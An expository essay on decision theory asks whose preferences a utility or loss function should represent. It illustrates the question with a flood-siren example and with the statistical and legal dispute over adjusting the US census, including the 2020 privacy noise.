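# Whose Preferences Should a Utility or Loss Function Represent?

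## What utility and loss functions say and what they leave open

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its standard rule has two forms. Economists and philosophers usually tell the chooser to maximise expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Statisticians usually tell the chooser to minimise expected loss, where loss is a number for how bad an act or an estimate is, given the truth. Both forms need numbers that come from somebody's preferences. A person deciding on their own account can use their own. But when a public body issues a flood warning, or publishes population counts like those statisticians disputed after the 1980 United States census, the consequences fall on people who want different things. Writers on the problem have proposed using the preferences of whoever has to decide, of a judge with no stake in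 the matter, or of an imagined person who might turn out to be anyone affected. Others have proposed a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The mathematics of utility is compatible with all of these proposals.

### From a ranking to numbers

A preference relation is a ranking of options by some person or body, written "x is at least as good as y". They prefer x to y if they rank x at least as good as y but not the reverse, and they are indifferent if they rank each at least as good as the other. The options include lotteries, which yield different outcomes with stated probabilities.

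Early in the twentieth century many economists doubted that such a ranking could support numbers. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that choices reveal only an order. If you pick tea over coffee and coffee over milk, we can score the three drinks 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 100, 0 and −8. The rule of maximising expected utility would then be useless, because its advice would depend on which numbers we happened to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example in which the chance of rain is 0.6 and you are deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If being dry without an umbrella scores 10, being dry with one scores 5 and being wet scores 0, carrying it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the scores are instead 8, 4 and 2, which keep the same order, leaving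 it becomes the better choice, by 4.4 to 4.

In 1926, Frank Ramsey found a way to measure utility by looking at how people rank lotteries as well as sure things, and the mathematician John von Neumann later rediscovered it. For example, Ana lives beside a river with a flood siren. From best to worst, she ranks a quiet night, a false alarm, a flood with a warning and a flood without one. We can give the quiet night utility 1 and the unwarned flood utility 0. These two numbers are arbitrary, like 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water. We then ask Ana which lottery between these two extremes would be exactly as good as a false alarm. Suppose she names a 95% chance of a quiet night and a 5% chance of an unwarned flood. That lottery has expected utility 0.95, so the false alarm must have utility 0.95 too. If she equates a warned flood with a 45% chance of a quiet night and a 55%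 chance of an unwarned flood, the warned flood has utility 0.45.

This only works if Ana's preferences hang together. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), adding the proof in the second edition of 1947. Modern presentations usually give four axioms:

- *Completeness*: the chooser can rank any two options, or is indifferent between them. Ana can compare a false alarm with a one-in-ten chance of an unwarned flood; "I can't say" is not an allowed answer.
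- *Transitivity*: if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z. Since Ana prefers a quiet night to a false alarm and a false alarm to a flood, she prefers a quiet night to a flood.
- *Continuity*: if x is better than y and y better than z, some lottery between x and z is exactly as good as y. Someone who would put up with a false alarm to avoid any chance of an unwarned flood, however tiny, violates this.
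- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their order. If Ana prefers a false alarm to an unwarned flood, she also prefers "heads a false alarm, tails a quiet night" to "heads an unwarned flood, tails a quiet night".

(*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a fifth, which makes the chooser indifferent between lotteries that give the same prizes with the same overall probabilities, however many stages they have. Many authors build this into the definition of a lottery.)

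The theorem has two parts. First, a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. These numbers are the person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Second, any two sets of such numbers for the same person differ only by a positive scaling factor, an added constant, or both.

Rescaling is harmless because multiplying every utility by 20 and then subtracting 20, for example, does the same to the expected utility of every lottery, so the order of the lotteries doesn't change. Ana's four outcomes now have utilities of 0, −1, −11 and −20 instead of 1, 0.95, 0.45 and 0. The ratios between gaps also stay the same. On either scale, the step from a warned to an unwarned flood is nine times the step from a quiet night to a false alarm. But we can't say that one outcome is "twice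 as good" as another, because that ratio depends on the scale, just as 20 degrees Celsius is no longer twice 10 degrees when both are converted to Fahrenheit.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Their construction does not make utility a measure of pleasure or of how well Ana's life is going. The ranking behind it need not be selfish either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a parent's preference to die rather than let a child die as a preference like any other.

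### Loss is utility turned upside down

Statisticians arrived at the same structure in a different way. MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, traces it to a 1939 paper by Abraham Wald that brought estimation and hypothesis testing under one general theory of decisions. Wald gave the mature version in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). A "weight function" gives the loss from making a particular decision when a particular possibility is the truth. The loss is never negative, and it is zero for a correct decision. Wald's "risk" is the expected loss plus the expected cost of collecting the data, calculated separately for each possible truth.

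Later authors mostly drop the data costs and use "risk" for expected loss alone. If the possible truths have probabilities, one can average the risk over them too. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, called the procedure that minimises this average the Bayes solution. The flood problem is the simplest case, with no data to collect and a single probability.

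You can turn a utility function U into a loss function by putting a minus sign in front, since minimising the expected value of −U is the same as maximising the expected value of U. Statisticians often prefer a second method, which the MIT lecture notes *Decision Theory* (2003) set out. For each possible truth, they subtract the utility of the chosen act from the utility of the best act available. If there is no flood, Ana's best result is 0 and sounding the siren gives −1, so a false alarm has loss 1. If there is a flood, her best result is −11 and silence gives −20, so a missed flood has loss 9.

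The second method leads to the same choices. Suppose the chance of a flood is 0.20. Sounding the siren has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−11) = −3, and silence has one of 0.2 × (−20) = −4. The expected losses are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the siren and 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for silence. Sounding the siren is better by exactly 1 both times, because the subtraction took the same expected amount from each act. This relies on the siren having no effect on whether the river floods. The losses of 1 and 9 measure how much the choice matters to Ana in each case, but they no longer show how bad a flood is for her.

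Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, point out that the mean is only one property of a loss distribution, and that a low mean can coexist with rare disasters. This is a fair objection to minimising the average when the losses are sums of money or squared errors chosen for convenience. It has much less force when the losses are derived from von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which already reflect the chooser's aversion to disaster. Anyone who still wants to depart from the mean has to reject one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, usually independence.

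### Two people and one siren

Ben lives in the same valley as Ana. Ana's loss is 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a missed flood, while Ben's losses are 4 and 6. Both trust the same forecast, which gives a flood probability of p.

Write F for the loss from a false alarm and M for the loss from a missed flood. Sounding the siren goes wrong only if there is no flood, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. Silence goes wrong only if there is one, so its expected loss is p × M. Sounding the siren is therefore better when

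(1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

Ana's threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10 and Ben's is 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.40. With a forecast of 0.20 they want opposite things:

| | Threshold | Expected loss, siren | Expected loss, silence | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.8 | Siren |
| Ben | 0.40 | 3.2 | 1.2 | Silence |

Neither has made a mistake. They agree on the facts, they agree on the probability, and each follows the rule perfectly.

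Multiplying Ben's losses by ten, to 40 and 60, raises his expected losses to 32 and 12. Silence still has the lower expected loss, and his threshold is still 40 / 100, or 0.40. Any positive multiplier cancels out of the fraction in the same way. So an observer could not learn from Ben's choices about the siren, at any forecast, whether his "true" losses are 4 and 6 or 40 and 60. According to the theorem, his preferences do not determine which pair is the true one.

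The same kind of disagreement can affect an estimate, where it is harder to spot. Suppose the agency must publish a single figure for how high the river will rise. The course text *Statistical Decision Theory* shows that if the loss is α for each unit of underestimation and β for each unit of overestimation, the best figure is the level that the true value has probability α / (α + β) of not exceeding. If Ana's loss is 9 for every centimetre too low and 1 for every centimetre too high, she wants the level that the river has a 90% chance of not exceeding. Ben, whose losses are 6 and 4, wants the 60% level. They would publish different numbers from the same data, and a reader might take either one for a statement of fact.

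Differences in loss do not always matter this much. If both of them used squared error as their loss, the best figure for each would be the mean of the probability distribution, whatever number each multiplied the loss by. This is one attraction of squared error. A more practical one is that it gives statisticians a generic loss function to fall back on. As *Statistical Decision Theory* notes, there is seldom an obvious loss function for an estimate. A generic one may be sensible, but it is a convention, and someone would still have to show that it matches the preferences of anyone the estimate affects.

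### Whose ranking, and how to combine several

The theorem takes a ranking as given and turns it into numbers. It leaves two things open, and the first is whose ranking to start from. Wald similarly calls the weight function "a datum of the problem", meaning that it has to be in place before the statistics begins. In one of his examples, an inspector must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after testing a sample. The loss from accepting a bad batch grows with the share of defective items, the loss from rejecting a good one grows as that share falls, and two constants set the relative weight of the two errors. Wald thinks it will generally be possible to choose constants that express "the preference scale" well enough for practical purposes. But the factory selling the goods and the customer buying them would presumably choose different constants, and he does not say whose preferences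 the scale should represent. *Decision Theory* uses the preferences of the individual making the decision, which is natural enough in a textbook, where one person usually decides and bears the results.

Even naming a person may not settle which ranking a utility function should represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proposal by the economist Amartya Sen that each of us is best described by three rankings: one for narrow self-interest, one that includes our sympathy for others, and one for the commitments we would keep at our own expense. On the same night, Ana might rank silence higher for her own comfort and the siren higher out of duty to her neighbours. The philosopher John Broome reads utility as a measure of what is objectively better, in which case the ranking need not match anyone's actual preferences. The axioms are compatible with all of these readings.

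The second open question is how to combine several people's rankings into one. Suppose the valley counts the siren as better or worse only when Ana and Ben agree. Then it has no ranking for any forecast between 0.10 and 0.40, so completeness fails and the theorem yields no utility function for the valley. Adding their losses would always give an answer, but it requires a common unit. Their separate preferences do not supply one, because each person's losses can be rescaled without changing the preferences they represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difficulty with Alice and Bob, whose utilities each come from their own preferences, with no preferences that span both people. It compares treating her 10 as equal to his 10 to assuming that an A in differential equations equals an A in basket weaving.

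Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that they were considering only the utilities of one person, and that their argument implied nothing about comparisons between different people. When they needed such comparisons for their theory of games, they assumed that all the players want money, or something like it, which can be transferred freely and which the theory treats as identical with utility. They made this assumption to simplify the analysis of games and did not derive it from the axioms.

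The theorem's axioms support averaging over chances but not averaging over people, even though the arithmetic is the same. They describe how one chooser trades a gain in one possible future against a loss in another. When the gain is Ana's and the loss is Ben's, there may be no single chooser who makes the trade. Holland and Tanabe give a case from machine learning, where a system with the best average performance can do badly for under-represented groups. Whether the average is still the right target then depends on how much errors for each group should count, which the axioms do not settle.

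The theorem describes what consistent preferences look like, whether they are Ana's, Ben's, a saint's or a miser's. Singling out one person's preferences as the right source of public policy would require a premise about who ought to count. The four axioms contain no such premise, which is not a flaw in a theorem about consistency.

Justifying a decision to other people takes more than the theorem. Suppose the agency sounds the siren at a forecast of 0.20 and tells Ben that it was minimising expected loss, as any rational decision maker must. Ben can accept the forecast and all four axioms and still correctly reply that, by his losses, the agency picked the worse act. The agency also has to give him a reason for using Ana's figures, or some blend of hers and his, and that reason has to come from ethics, law or politics. It would have much less to justify at a forecast of 0.05 or 0.60, since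 Ana and Ben would then want the same act.

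## The objection in practice: correcting the United States census

The United States counts its population every ten years. The results determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives and therefore how many votes it casts for president. States also use the results to draw political districts, and federal agencies use them to distribute funding. According to The Census Project's *Five reasons a robust decennial census benefits all Americans* (2017), states received nearly $590 billion in 2015 from 16 large programmes that use census results in this way.

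Every census misses some people and counts others twice. The difference is the net undercount, which is larger for some groups than for others. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Wisconsin v. City of New York* (1996), the estimated net undercount in 1940 was 5.4% for the whole population and 8.4% for Black residents. By 1980 it had fallen to 1.2% overall but was still 4.9% for Black residents.

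Correcting these errors creates losers, because the House has a fixed number of seats and many programmes have fixed budgets. Suppose two states, North and South, have a million residents each and divide $100 million in proportion to their census counts. The census misses 50,000 people in North and 10,000 in South, so North gets about $49 million and South about $51 million. A perfect correction raises both counts but moves about $1 million from South to North. If the census had missed 50,000 people in each state, the same correction would have moved no money. The Population Reference Bureau, a demographic research organisation, makes the same point about cities, saying that a city gains a larger share only if its undercount is much greater than that of other areas.

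House seats work the same way. After the 2000 census, Utah sued to have its overseas missionaries counted in its population. The Congressional Research Service's *Census 2000* (2001) notes that counting them would have given Utah a seat that went to North Carolina. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the 1980 census, called to defend rural areas, the opening speaker complained that large cities wanted undercount estimates added to their totals because more than $50 billion in federal aid depended on population.

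### Spencer's objection

Statisticians can estimate how many people a census missed, but their corrections contain errors too. The corrected figures will usually be closer to the truth in some states and further from it in others. To call one set of figures better overall, someone has to assign a loss to the error in each state and combine the losses, normally by adding them.

In 1986 Bruce Spencer, a statistician at Northwestern University, challenged this step in a paper called "Conceptual Issues in Measuring Improvement in Population Estimates". Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, reports the criticism in a footnote: whose preferences should go into a von Neumann–Morgenstern loss function, and how? (This is Coleman's summary, not Spencer's wording. Coleman's own answer is to question an impartial decision-maker with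 no stake in any particular area.)

Adding up losses from census errors means that a smaller error in Texas can offset a larger one in Vermont, though Vermont has not agreed to that exchange. A function that penalises all errors also doesn't describe what any one state wants, because a state that the census overcounts gains from the mistake and would presumably rather keep it.

### Does the choice of function change the answer?

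The objection matters mainly when sensible loss functions lead to different decisions. In 1987 Allen Schirm and Samuel Preston published a simulation suggesting that they can. Cohen and Zhang (1988), in *Some Comments on Schirm and Preston*, reran the simulation at the Census Bureau.

The simulation started from the 1980 counts for the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Each run gave every state a "true" population by drawing random undercount rates, centred on national estimates, for its Black population and for everyone else. The correction then multiplied each group's count by a single national factor, which was exactly right for the country but only roughly right for any one state. Cohen and Zhang did this 1,000 times under each of nine assumptions about how much the undercount varied between states, and checked whether the correction brought the states' shares of the national population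 closer to their true values.

They measured closeness in two ways, by adding up the absolute errors and by adding up their squares. The two measures can disagree. Suppose the census gets four states' shares wrong by 1 unit each, while the corrected figures are exact for two states and wrong by 1.5 units for the other two. The correction cuts the total absolute error from 4 to 3 but raises the total squared error from 4 to 4.5.

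In the simulation, the correction reduced absolute error in 79% of runs and squared error in 67%. It reduced both in 62% of runs, and the two measures led to the same decision on whether to adjust in 77%. Cohen and Zhang found these results surprisingly pessimistic, given that the national factors had no error.

They then tried two other functions. In both, a is a state's published count and t is its true population, while A and T are the national totals. The *count loss* adds up (a − t)² / t over the states, so it penalises any error in a state's number. The *share loss* adds up t × (a/t − A/T)², which is zero if every state's number is wrong by the same percentage. Cohen and Zhang also repeated the exercise with Hispanic residents as a third group.

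| Functions compared | Groups | Runs where they agree | Runs where both favour adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute and squared error on shares | 2 | 77% | 62% |
| Absolute and squared error on shares | 3 | 84% | 70% |
| Count loss and share loss | 2 | 92% | 87% |
| Count loss and share loss | 3 | 94% | 87% |

Cohen and Zhang preferred the second pair because they thought plain squared error on shares was badly weighted. They borrowed a test from the statistician John Tukey, in which cutting every state into m identical smaller states should not change the total loss. Absolute error passes because a state whose share is wrong by d becomes m states that are each wrong by d/m, and m × d/m = d. Squared error fails because the total becomes m × (d/m)² = d²/m, so cutting every state into ten would reduce the loss by nine tenths without making the estimates any better. They concluded that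 squared error gives small states too much weight. Small states tend to have proportionately fewer minority residents, and so smaller undercounts, which they thought might explain why squared error favoured adjustment less often.

Tukey's test does expose a fault in squared error, but it seems to be the opposite one, that large states get too much weight. Take two states, one ten times as populous as the other, and suppose the census understates both shares by 1% of their true value. The larger state's error is ten times as big, so its squared error is a hundred times as big, for only ten times as many people. Dividing by population, the remedy that Cohen and Zhang suggest, gives small states more weight. A likelier explanation for the 67% is that a few large states dominate the sum, so an unlucky draw in one of them can decide the result of a run. The test also rests on the value judgement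 that residents are the units that matter, which someone who sees apportionment as dividing power among states might not accept.

The 92% needs a discount as well. In a companion paper, Cohen and Zhang (1988), in *A Comparison of Aggregate and Proportional Loss Functions in Adjustment*, show that

count loss = share loss + (A − T)² / T,

where the last term is a penalty for getting the national total wrong. The correction in the simulation always got that total right. So whenever the share loss favoured adjustment, the count loss had to favour it too, and much of the agreement comes from the algebra. It is weak evidence about functions that have less in common.

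The right choice between these two functions depends on how the figures will be used. Cohen and Zhang imagine a census that misses every man and counts every woman perfectly. It would probably work very well for dividing seats and money, which depend on shares, and terribly for programmes open only to places above a certain population. They also generated random corrections for two artificial populations. Of the corrections that reduced the count loss for states, only 41% in one population and 52% in the other also reduced the share loss. But when the correction factors were reasonably accurate, the two functions agreed at least 89% of the time.

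Absolute and squared error on shares also agreed more often when the correction was better. Cohen and Zhang varied the correlation between the correction and the true undercount rates. At a correlation of 0.50, both measures favoured adjustment in 52% of runs, and at 0.70 in 90%. A perfect correction would score best under any sensible loss function. The choice of whose preferences to use therefore matters mainly when the correction is mediocre, much as Ana and Ben disagree about the siren only at middling forecasts.

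### The dispute over the 1990 census

The Census Bureau planned to correct the 1990 census with a method that biologists use to count animals. In the Supreme Court's example of the method, a quick count of a pumpkin field finds 10,000 pumpkins, including 1,000 in one small section. A careful recount of that section finds 1,100. The quick count missed about 100 pumpkins for every 1,000 it found, so the field probably holds 11,000. For the census, the recount was a survey of sample areas after the main count. The Bureau would calculate a separate correction for each of more than 1,000 groups, defined by location, age, sex, race and whether people owned or rented their homes.

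The Bureau's director decided in 1987 to adjust the 1990 census, but the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, overruled the decision within months. Several plaintiffs sued, and the department agreed to reconsider. In July 1991 the Bureau recommended adjustment. *Accuracy of the 1990 Census and Undercount Adjustments* (Mulry and Spencer, 1993) describes the analysis behind this recommendation. Spencer is the statistician who had raised the objection in 1986. The Bureau estimated the likely errors in the adjusted and unadjusted figures for the nation, the states and smaller areas, then used loss functions to weigh errors in different places against each other.

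The Secretary of Commerce, Robert Mosbacher, refused to adjust the census. He thought adjustment might improve the national total, but he gave priority to "distributive accuracy", meaning the right proportions of people in different areas, and was not confident that adjustment would improve that. He wanted to be certain before giving up a 200-year-old way of counting. He also worried about manipulation, because small changes in the method could move House seats and officials could work out the effect before choosing a method. Mulry and Spencer point out that the department relied on criteria other than the Bureau's aggregate loss functions.

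Other statisticians attacked the Bureau's analysis on technical grounds. Freedman, Wachter and colleagues (1993) argued in *Adjusting the Census of 1990* that adjustment techniques might help with a large undercount but were unlikely to improve on the census when the undercount was small. In *Adjusting the U.S. Census of 1990*, Freedman, Wachter and colleagues (1994) argued that the loss function analysis depended on unreasonable assumptions about the errors, and that more realistic ones favoured the unadjusted census. Adjustment is difficult partly because surveys tend to miss the same people as the census. The Population Reference Bureau cites an estimate by Wachter and Freedman that both missed 3 million people in 1990. Matching survey records to census records also produces mistakes, for instance when people move house or spell their names differently.

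The case reached the Supreme Court in 1996. A lower court had required the government to justify its failure to make the count as accurate as it could. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling, partly because "accurate" has more than one meaning. If the census missed 10 million people and the government added them all to one state, the national total would be correct, but the distribution among the states would almost certainly be much worse. The Constitution does not specify which kind of accuracy matters more. Congress had given the Secretary authority over the census, and it was reasonable for him to prefer distributive accuracy because the purpose of the census is to divide seats among the states.

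### Which disagreements were about values?

If everyone accepted the same probabilities for every error in both sets of figures, as Ana and Ben accept the same flood forecast, any of these disagreements that remained would be about values.

Freedman and colleagues argued that the Bureau had misjudged the errors in its own correction. Better evidence could in principle settle that dispute, whatever loss function one uses. One would still have to choose between numerical and distributive accuracy, though this choice divided the parties less than one might expect. The plaintiffs told the Supreme Court that distributive accuracy was an appropriate criterion, but argued that the Secretary had been wrong to treat evidence of a better national count as irrelevant to it.

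The burden of proof reflects both a belief and a preference. The Secretary presumed that the traditional count had the better distribution unless someone showed otherwise, which is partly a belief about how well the traditional method works. Demanding certainty before changing it also implies a preference, because it treats a mistaken adjustment as worse than a mistaken refusal. By the same formula as for the siren, a loss of 9 for a mistaken adjustment and 1 for a mistaken refusal would justify adjusting only when the chance that the adjusted figures are better exceeds 90%. A city with a large undercount might well reverse the two losses. The Court deferred to the Secretary because Congress had delegated the decision to him. It did not choose between such losses, and its reason for deferring leaves open why his preferences should be the ones that count.

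Spencer's later work shows how to separate the two kinds of question. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis for a Quinquennial Census*, Spencer, May and colleagues (2017) studied whether South Africa should hold an extra census in 2016 to improve the division of public money among provinces and municipalities. They gave each area a loss of *a* for every rand of underpayment and a gain of *b* for every rand of overpayment. Because the total budget is fixed, total overpayment equals total underpayment, and the combined loss is *c* times the sum of the absolute errors, where *c* = (*a* − *b*) / 2. If an extra rand helps one area as much as a missing rand hurts another, *c* is zero and misallocation causes no overall loss.

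The statistical work showed that the extra census would reduce the expected sum of absolute errors by about 36.9 billion rand over five years. It would cost about 3 billion rand more than a large survey. The benefit is only 369 million rand with c at 0.01, but 3.7 billion with c at 0.10, which is enough to cover the extra cost through better allocation alone. In 1980 Spencer had suggested 0.01 for an American programme, based on the gap between the interest rates at which local governments borrow and invest. In the South African study, Spencer and colleagues call the choice of c "inherently subjective" and say it should reflect decision-makers' willingness to spend tax money on fairer allocations. The government decided against the census and enlarged the survey instead.

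### After 1996: adjustment and privacy

In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that federal law forbids using sampling to produce the counts that divide House seats among the states. As the Congressional Research Service explained in March 2001, the ruling did not settle whether the Constitution also forbids it, and it did not bar adjusted figures for other purposes, such as drawing districts within a state. The Bureau nevertheless recommended against adjusting the 2000 redistricting data, and the Secretary released unadjusted figures. According to *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), the survey that followed the 2020 census still estimated a net undercount of 4.99% for Hispanic residents and 1.92% for Texas. South Africa, by contrast, has adjusted every census since at least 1996, as Spencer and colleagues note.

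For the 2020 census, the Bureau also added errors on purpose to protect privacy. Detailed statistics can reveal facts about individuals, and the 2010 census produced about 25 published statistics for every person counted. The Bureau adopted differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published figures would look much the same whether or not any one person's record was included. A number called ε limits the privacy loss, and a lower ε means more privacy and more noise.

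The noise can affect some groups more than others. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) tested the system on possible voting district plans for East Ramapo, New York. In many of the plans, the noisy data undercounted the districts where a minority group was the majority, and it never overcounted them. However, *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* cites simulations in which ordinary counting errors matter much more than privacy noise for counties, and about as much for census blocks, the smallest areas.

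Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, treat ε as a choice for society. Computer scientists can work out how much accuracy is lost at each level of privacy, but not which combination to pick. Their general model adds up everyone's utilities and allows people to differ in how much they value privacy and accuracy. It measures accuracy by squared error, and Abowd and Schmutte acknowledge that this choice matters because, except in the simplest case, no method of adding noise is best for every user of the data.

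Their main example is federal money for disadvantaged pupils, which goes to about 13,000 school districts according to counts of eligible children. They set the cost of privacy loss at $1,400 per child for each unit of ε, based on what identity theft costs its victims. The best ε then depends on how heavily one weights privacy relative to accuracy.

| Weight on privacy relative to accuracy | Best ε | Typical error per district | Error per pupil |
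|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4.74 | $1,334 | $0.38 |
| 1 | 2.52 | $2,509 | $0.70 |
| about 16,000 | 0.1 | about $63,000 | about $18 |

Privacy advocates typically recommend values of ε below 1 and much closer to zero. The last row works backwards from an ε of 0.1, which is best in Abowd and Schmutte's formula only if privacy counts about 16,000 times as much as accuracy. An advocate could reply that identity theft is a poor measure of what people lose when the government exposes their data. Abowd and Schmutte recount that during the Second World War the Census Bureau gave the army small-area data, which the army used to intern Japanese Americans.

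Even an agreed weight would leave Spencer's question partly open. The example measures privacy loss by adding up the losses of the children whose records are in the database, but it measures accuracy loss by an imaginary planner's dislike of misallocated money. Abowd and Schmutte acknowledge this simplification and say they could have used the districts' own preferences instead. But they report that there is almost no evidence on how much people value accurate public statistics, and a district overpaid because of the noise might not mind the error.

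## First view: the preferences of whoever has to decide

The most direct answer to Spencer is that a loss function should represent the preferences of whoever has to make the decision. The American statistician Leonard Savage developed most of the theory behind this answer. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954), he started from a single person's choices and derived from them both the probabilities and the utilities in the expected utility rule.

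### One person's consistency

In one of Savage's examples, your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette, and a sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl. You can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The best choice depends on how likely you think the egg is to be rotten, and on how much you mind washing a saucer or losing five good eggs. Savage thought that two reasonable people with the same evidence could hold different probabilities, and that reasoning might never lead them to agree.

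Savage wanted his postulates mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency". If he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt uncomfortable in much the same way as when two of his beliefs contradicted each other, and he found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences. He admitted that he could not really refute someone who liked their circular preferences and saw no reason to give them up for an arbitrary theory. He could only describe his own discomfort and hope that they shared it.

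This makes the theory persuasive for one person, who has both a reason to remove a contradiction and the power to do so. But a difference between two people's preferences is not a contradiction that either of them needs to remove. Ana wants the siren to sound at a forecast of 0.20 and Ben wants silence, but neither has contradicted themselves, so neither has reason to feel the discomfort that Savage describes.

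The British statistician Dennis Lindley took a similar view in 1953. Statisticians cannot supply the losses on their own, so they need help from the person who asked the question and will bear the consequences of the answer. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), which draws on particle physics, gives a simple example. A physicist is 99% sure that a model is true and wonders whether to issue a press release. She also needs to consider how much she would lose by announcing something false and by keeping quiet about something true. A cautious physicist and one whose grant is about to run out could reasonably make different decisions with the same 99% confidence.

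In this example the same person makes the decision and lives with the result. In the dispute over the 1990 census, the Secretary of Commerce made the decision, but it was states and cities that had to live with the result. A defender of the personal view therefore has to say whether someone's preferences have authority because that person makes the decision or because that person lives with the result.

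### Deciding for other people

The usual reply is that the decider's preferences come first, and that other people count through what the decider cares about. Savage left room for this, since his list of possible consequences includes money, health, the well-being of others and the will of God. In his omelette example, a rotten egg in the bowl leaves you with a "justifiably furious wife", and her anger is one of the things you have to take into account.

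Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa turned the idea into a method for public decisions in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). They imagined a "supra decision maker", a single person who has to choose on behalf of a group and wants to respect its members' preferences. This person first finds out each member's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and then builds them into a utility function of their own. In the simplest case, with Ana and Ben as the group, it is

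U = k<sub>A</sub> × u<sub>A</sub> + k<sub>B</sub> × u<sub>B</sub>,

where u<sub>A</sub> and u<sub>B</sub> are Ana's and Ben's utilities and the two k's are weights. A supra decision maker who cares about how benefits are spread can add a term that multiplies u<sub>A</sub> by u<sub>B</sub>, so that having both people do well is worth more than the two gains taken separately.

The weights have to come from the supra decision maker. In the units used earlier, someone who gave Ana's and Ben's losses equal weight would sound the siren at any forecast above 0.25, while someone who gave Ben's losses a third of the weight would sound it above 0.175. At a forecast of 0.20, only the second person would sound it. Both are consistent and have taken Ana and Ben into account, and Savage's postulates give no reason to prefer one to the other.

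Still, somebody has to decide whether to sound a siren or adjust a census, and there is a case for making that person take responsibility for the judgement. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's blog post *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) gave the example of a rule for subsidising health insurance, under which some families are bound to lose. The commenter thought formal analysis would help, but wanted officials to feel responsible for the results, and worried that people would lose sight of this responsibility if a machine applied a previously agreed utility function. If a supra decision maker published the weights, the families who lost would at least know who was responsible.

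This is a good argument for having an identifiable person in charge, but a weaker one for using that person's preferences. Judges are also responsible for their decisions, but we expect them to apply the law whether or not they like the outcome.

Economists have often been reluctant to supply the values themselves. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, cites Paul Samuelson's 1947 view that economists can properly work out the consequences of value judgements they do not share, and reads this as leaving the choice of a social welfare function to society. But he also observes that economists commonly use "pragmatic" welfare functions, which combine guesses about society's values, some evidence on what people prefer, and a wish to keep the mathematics manageable. The weights may then come from an analyst whom nobody appointed as supra decision maker.

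The Secretary of Commerce at least got his authority from Congress. On the personal view, his preference for distributive accuracy was the right one to use because the decision was his. A different Secretary could have adjusted the same census on the same evidence and been equally right. That gives a city with a large undercount very little reason to think the decision was good.

The view helps even less when several people share the power to decide. Savage was willing to treat a conflict of interest as a difference of taste, remarking that two people may have different tastes for "taking a dollar from me and giving it to you". But his model of group decision assumes that everyone has the same utility function for the matter at hand and that only their probabilities differ. He compared the group to a jury, whose members are supposed to take their values from the law as the court explains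 it and to disagree only about the facts.

In one of his examples, Peter and Paul must make a joint bet on which way a large electorate has voted. Peter is certain that 55% voted in favour, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against. Suppose they agree to look at a random sample of 1,001 ballots and bet on whichever side is ahead in it. Each thinks this plan has only about a 0.0008 chance of backing the wrong side, so both can accept it even though neither has changed his mind. The plan works because they both want to win the same bet. When two states are dividing a fixed budget, a bigger sample may settle how many people the census missed, but the state that stands to lose money will still want to keep its share. Lindley, one of the firmest defenders of the personal view, later admitted that he knew of no coherent method for several decision makers.

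### Research without a client

Much statistical work has no particular decision maker. Researchers publish an estimate, and people they have never met use it years later. Savage noted that statisticians sometimes deal with this by assuming that the penalty for a wrong estimate is proportional to the squared error "for everyone concerned". That assumption may be adequate for estimates of the speed of light, but it is much less plausible for estimates of the population of Texas.

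Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, thought that decision theory did not belong in science. Kyburg (1977), in *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities*, recalls that Fisher dismissed statistical decision theory as "statistics for shopkeepers". In a 1955 passage that Spanos (2016) quotes in *Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference*, Fisher complained that people were reinterpreting tests of significance as "some kind of acceptance procedure" that led to decisions in Wald's sense. An acceptance procedure is a rule for passing or rejecting batches of goods, like the one Wald's factory inspector needed.

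Fisher's insult had an argument behind it. Shopkeepers know roughly what each kind of mistake costs, because they pay for both. Fisher held that in pure research any figure for the loss from a wrong conclusion could only be a pretence. He also thought that scientists had a duty to state conclusions that others could use in their own decisions. If a scientist has already adjusted the result to suit one set of losses, people with other losses will find it harder to use. *The potential and perils of preprocessing*, a 2013 paper on research in which one analyst prepares data for another, interprets Fisher's objection along these lines, as partly a refusal to treat every analysis as the last step before action.

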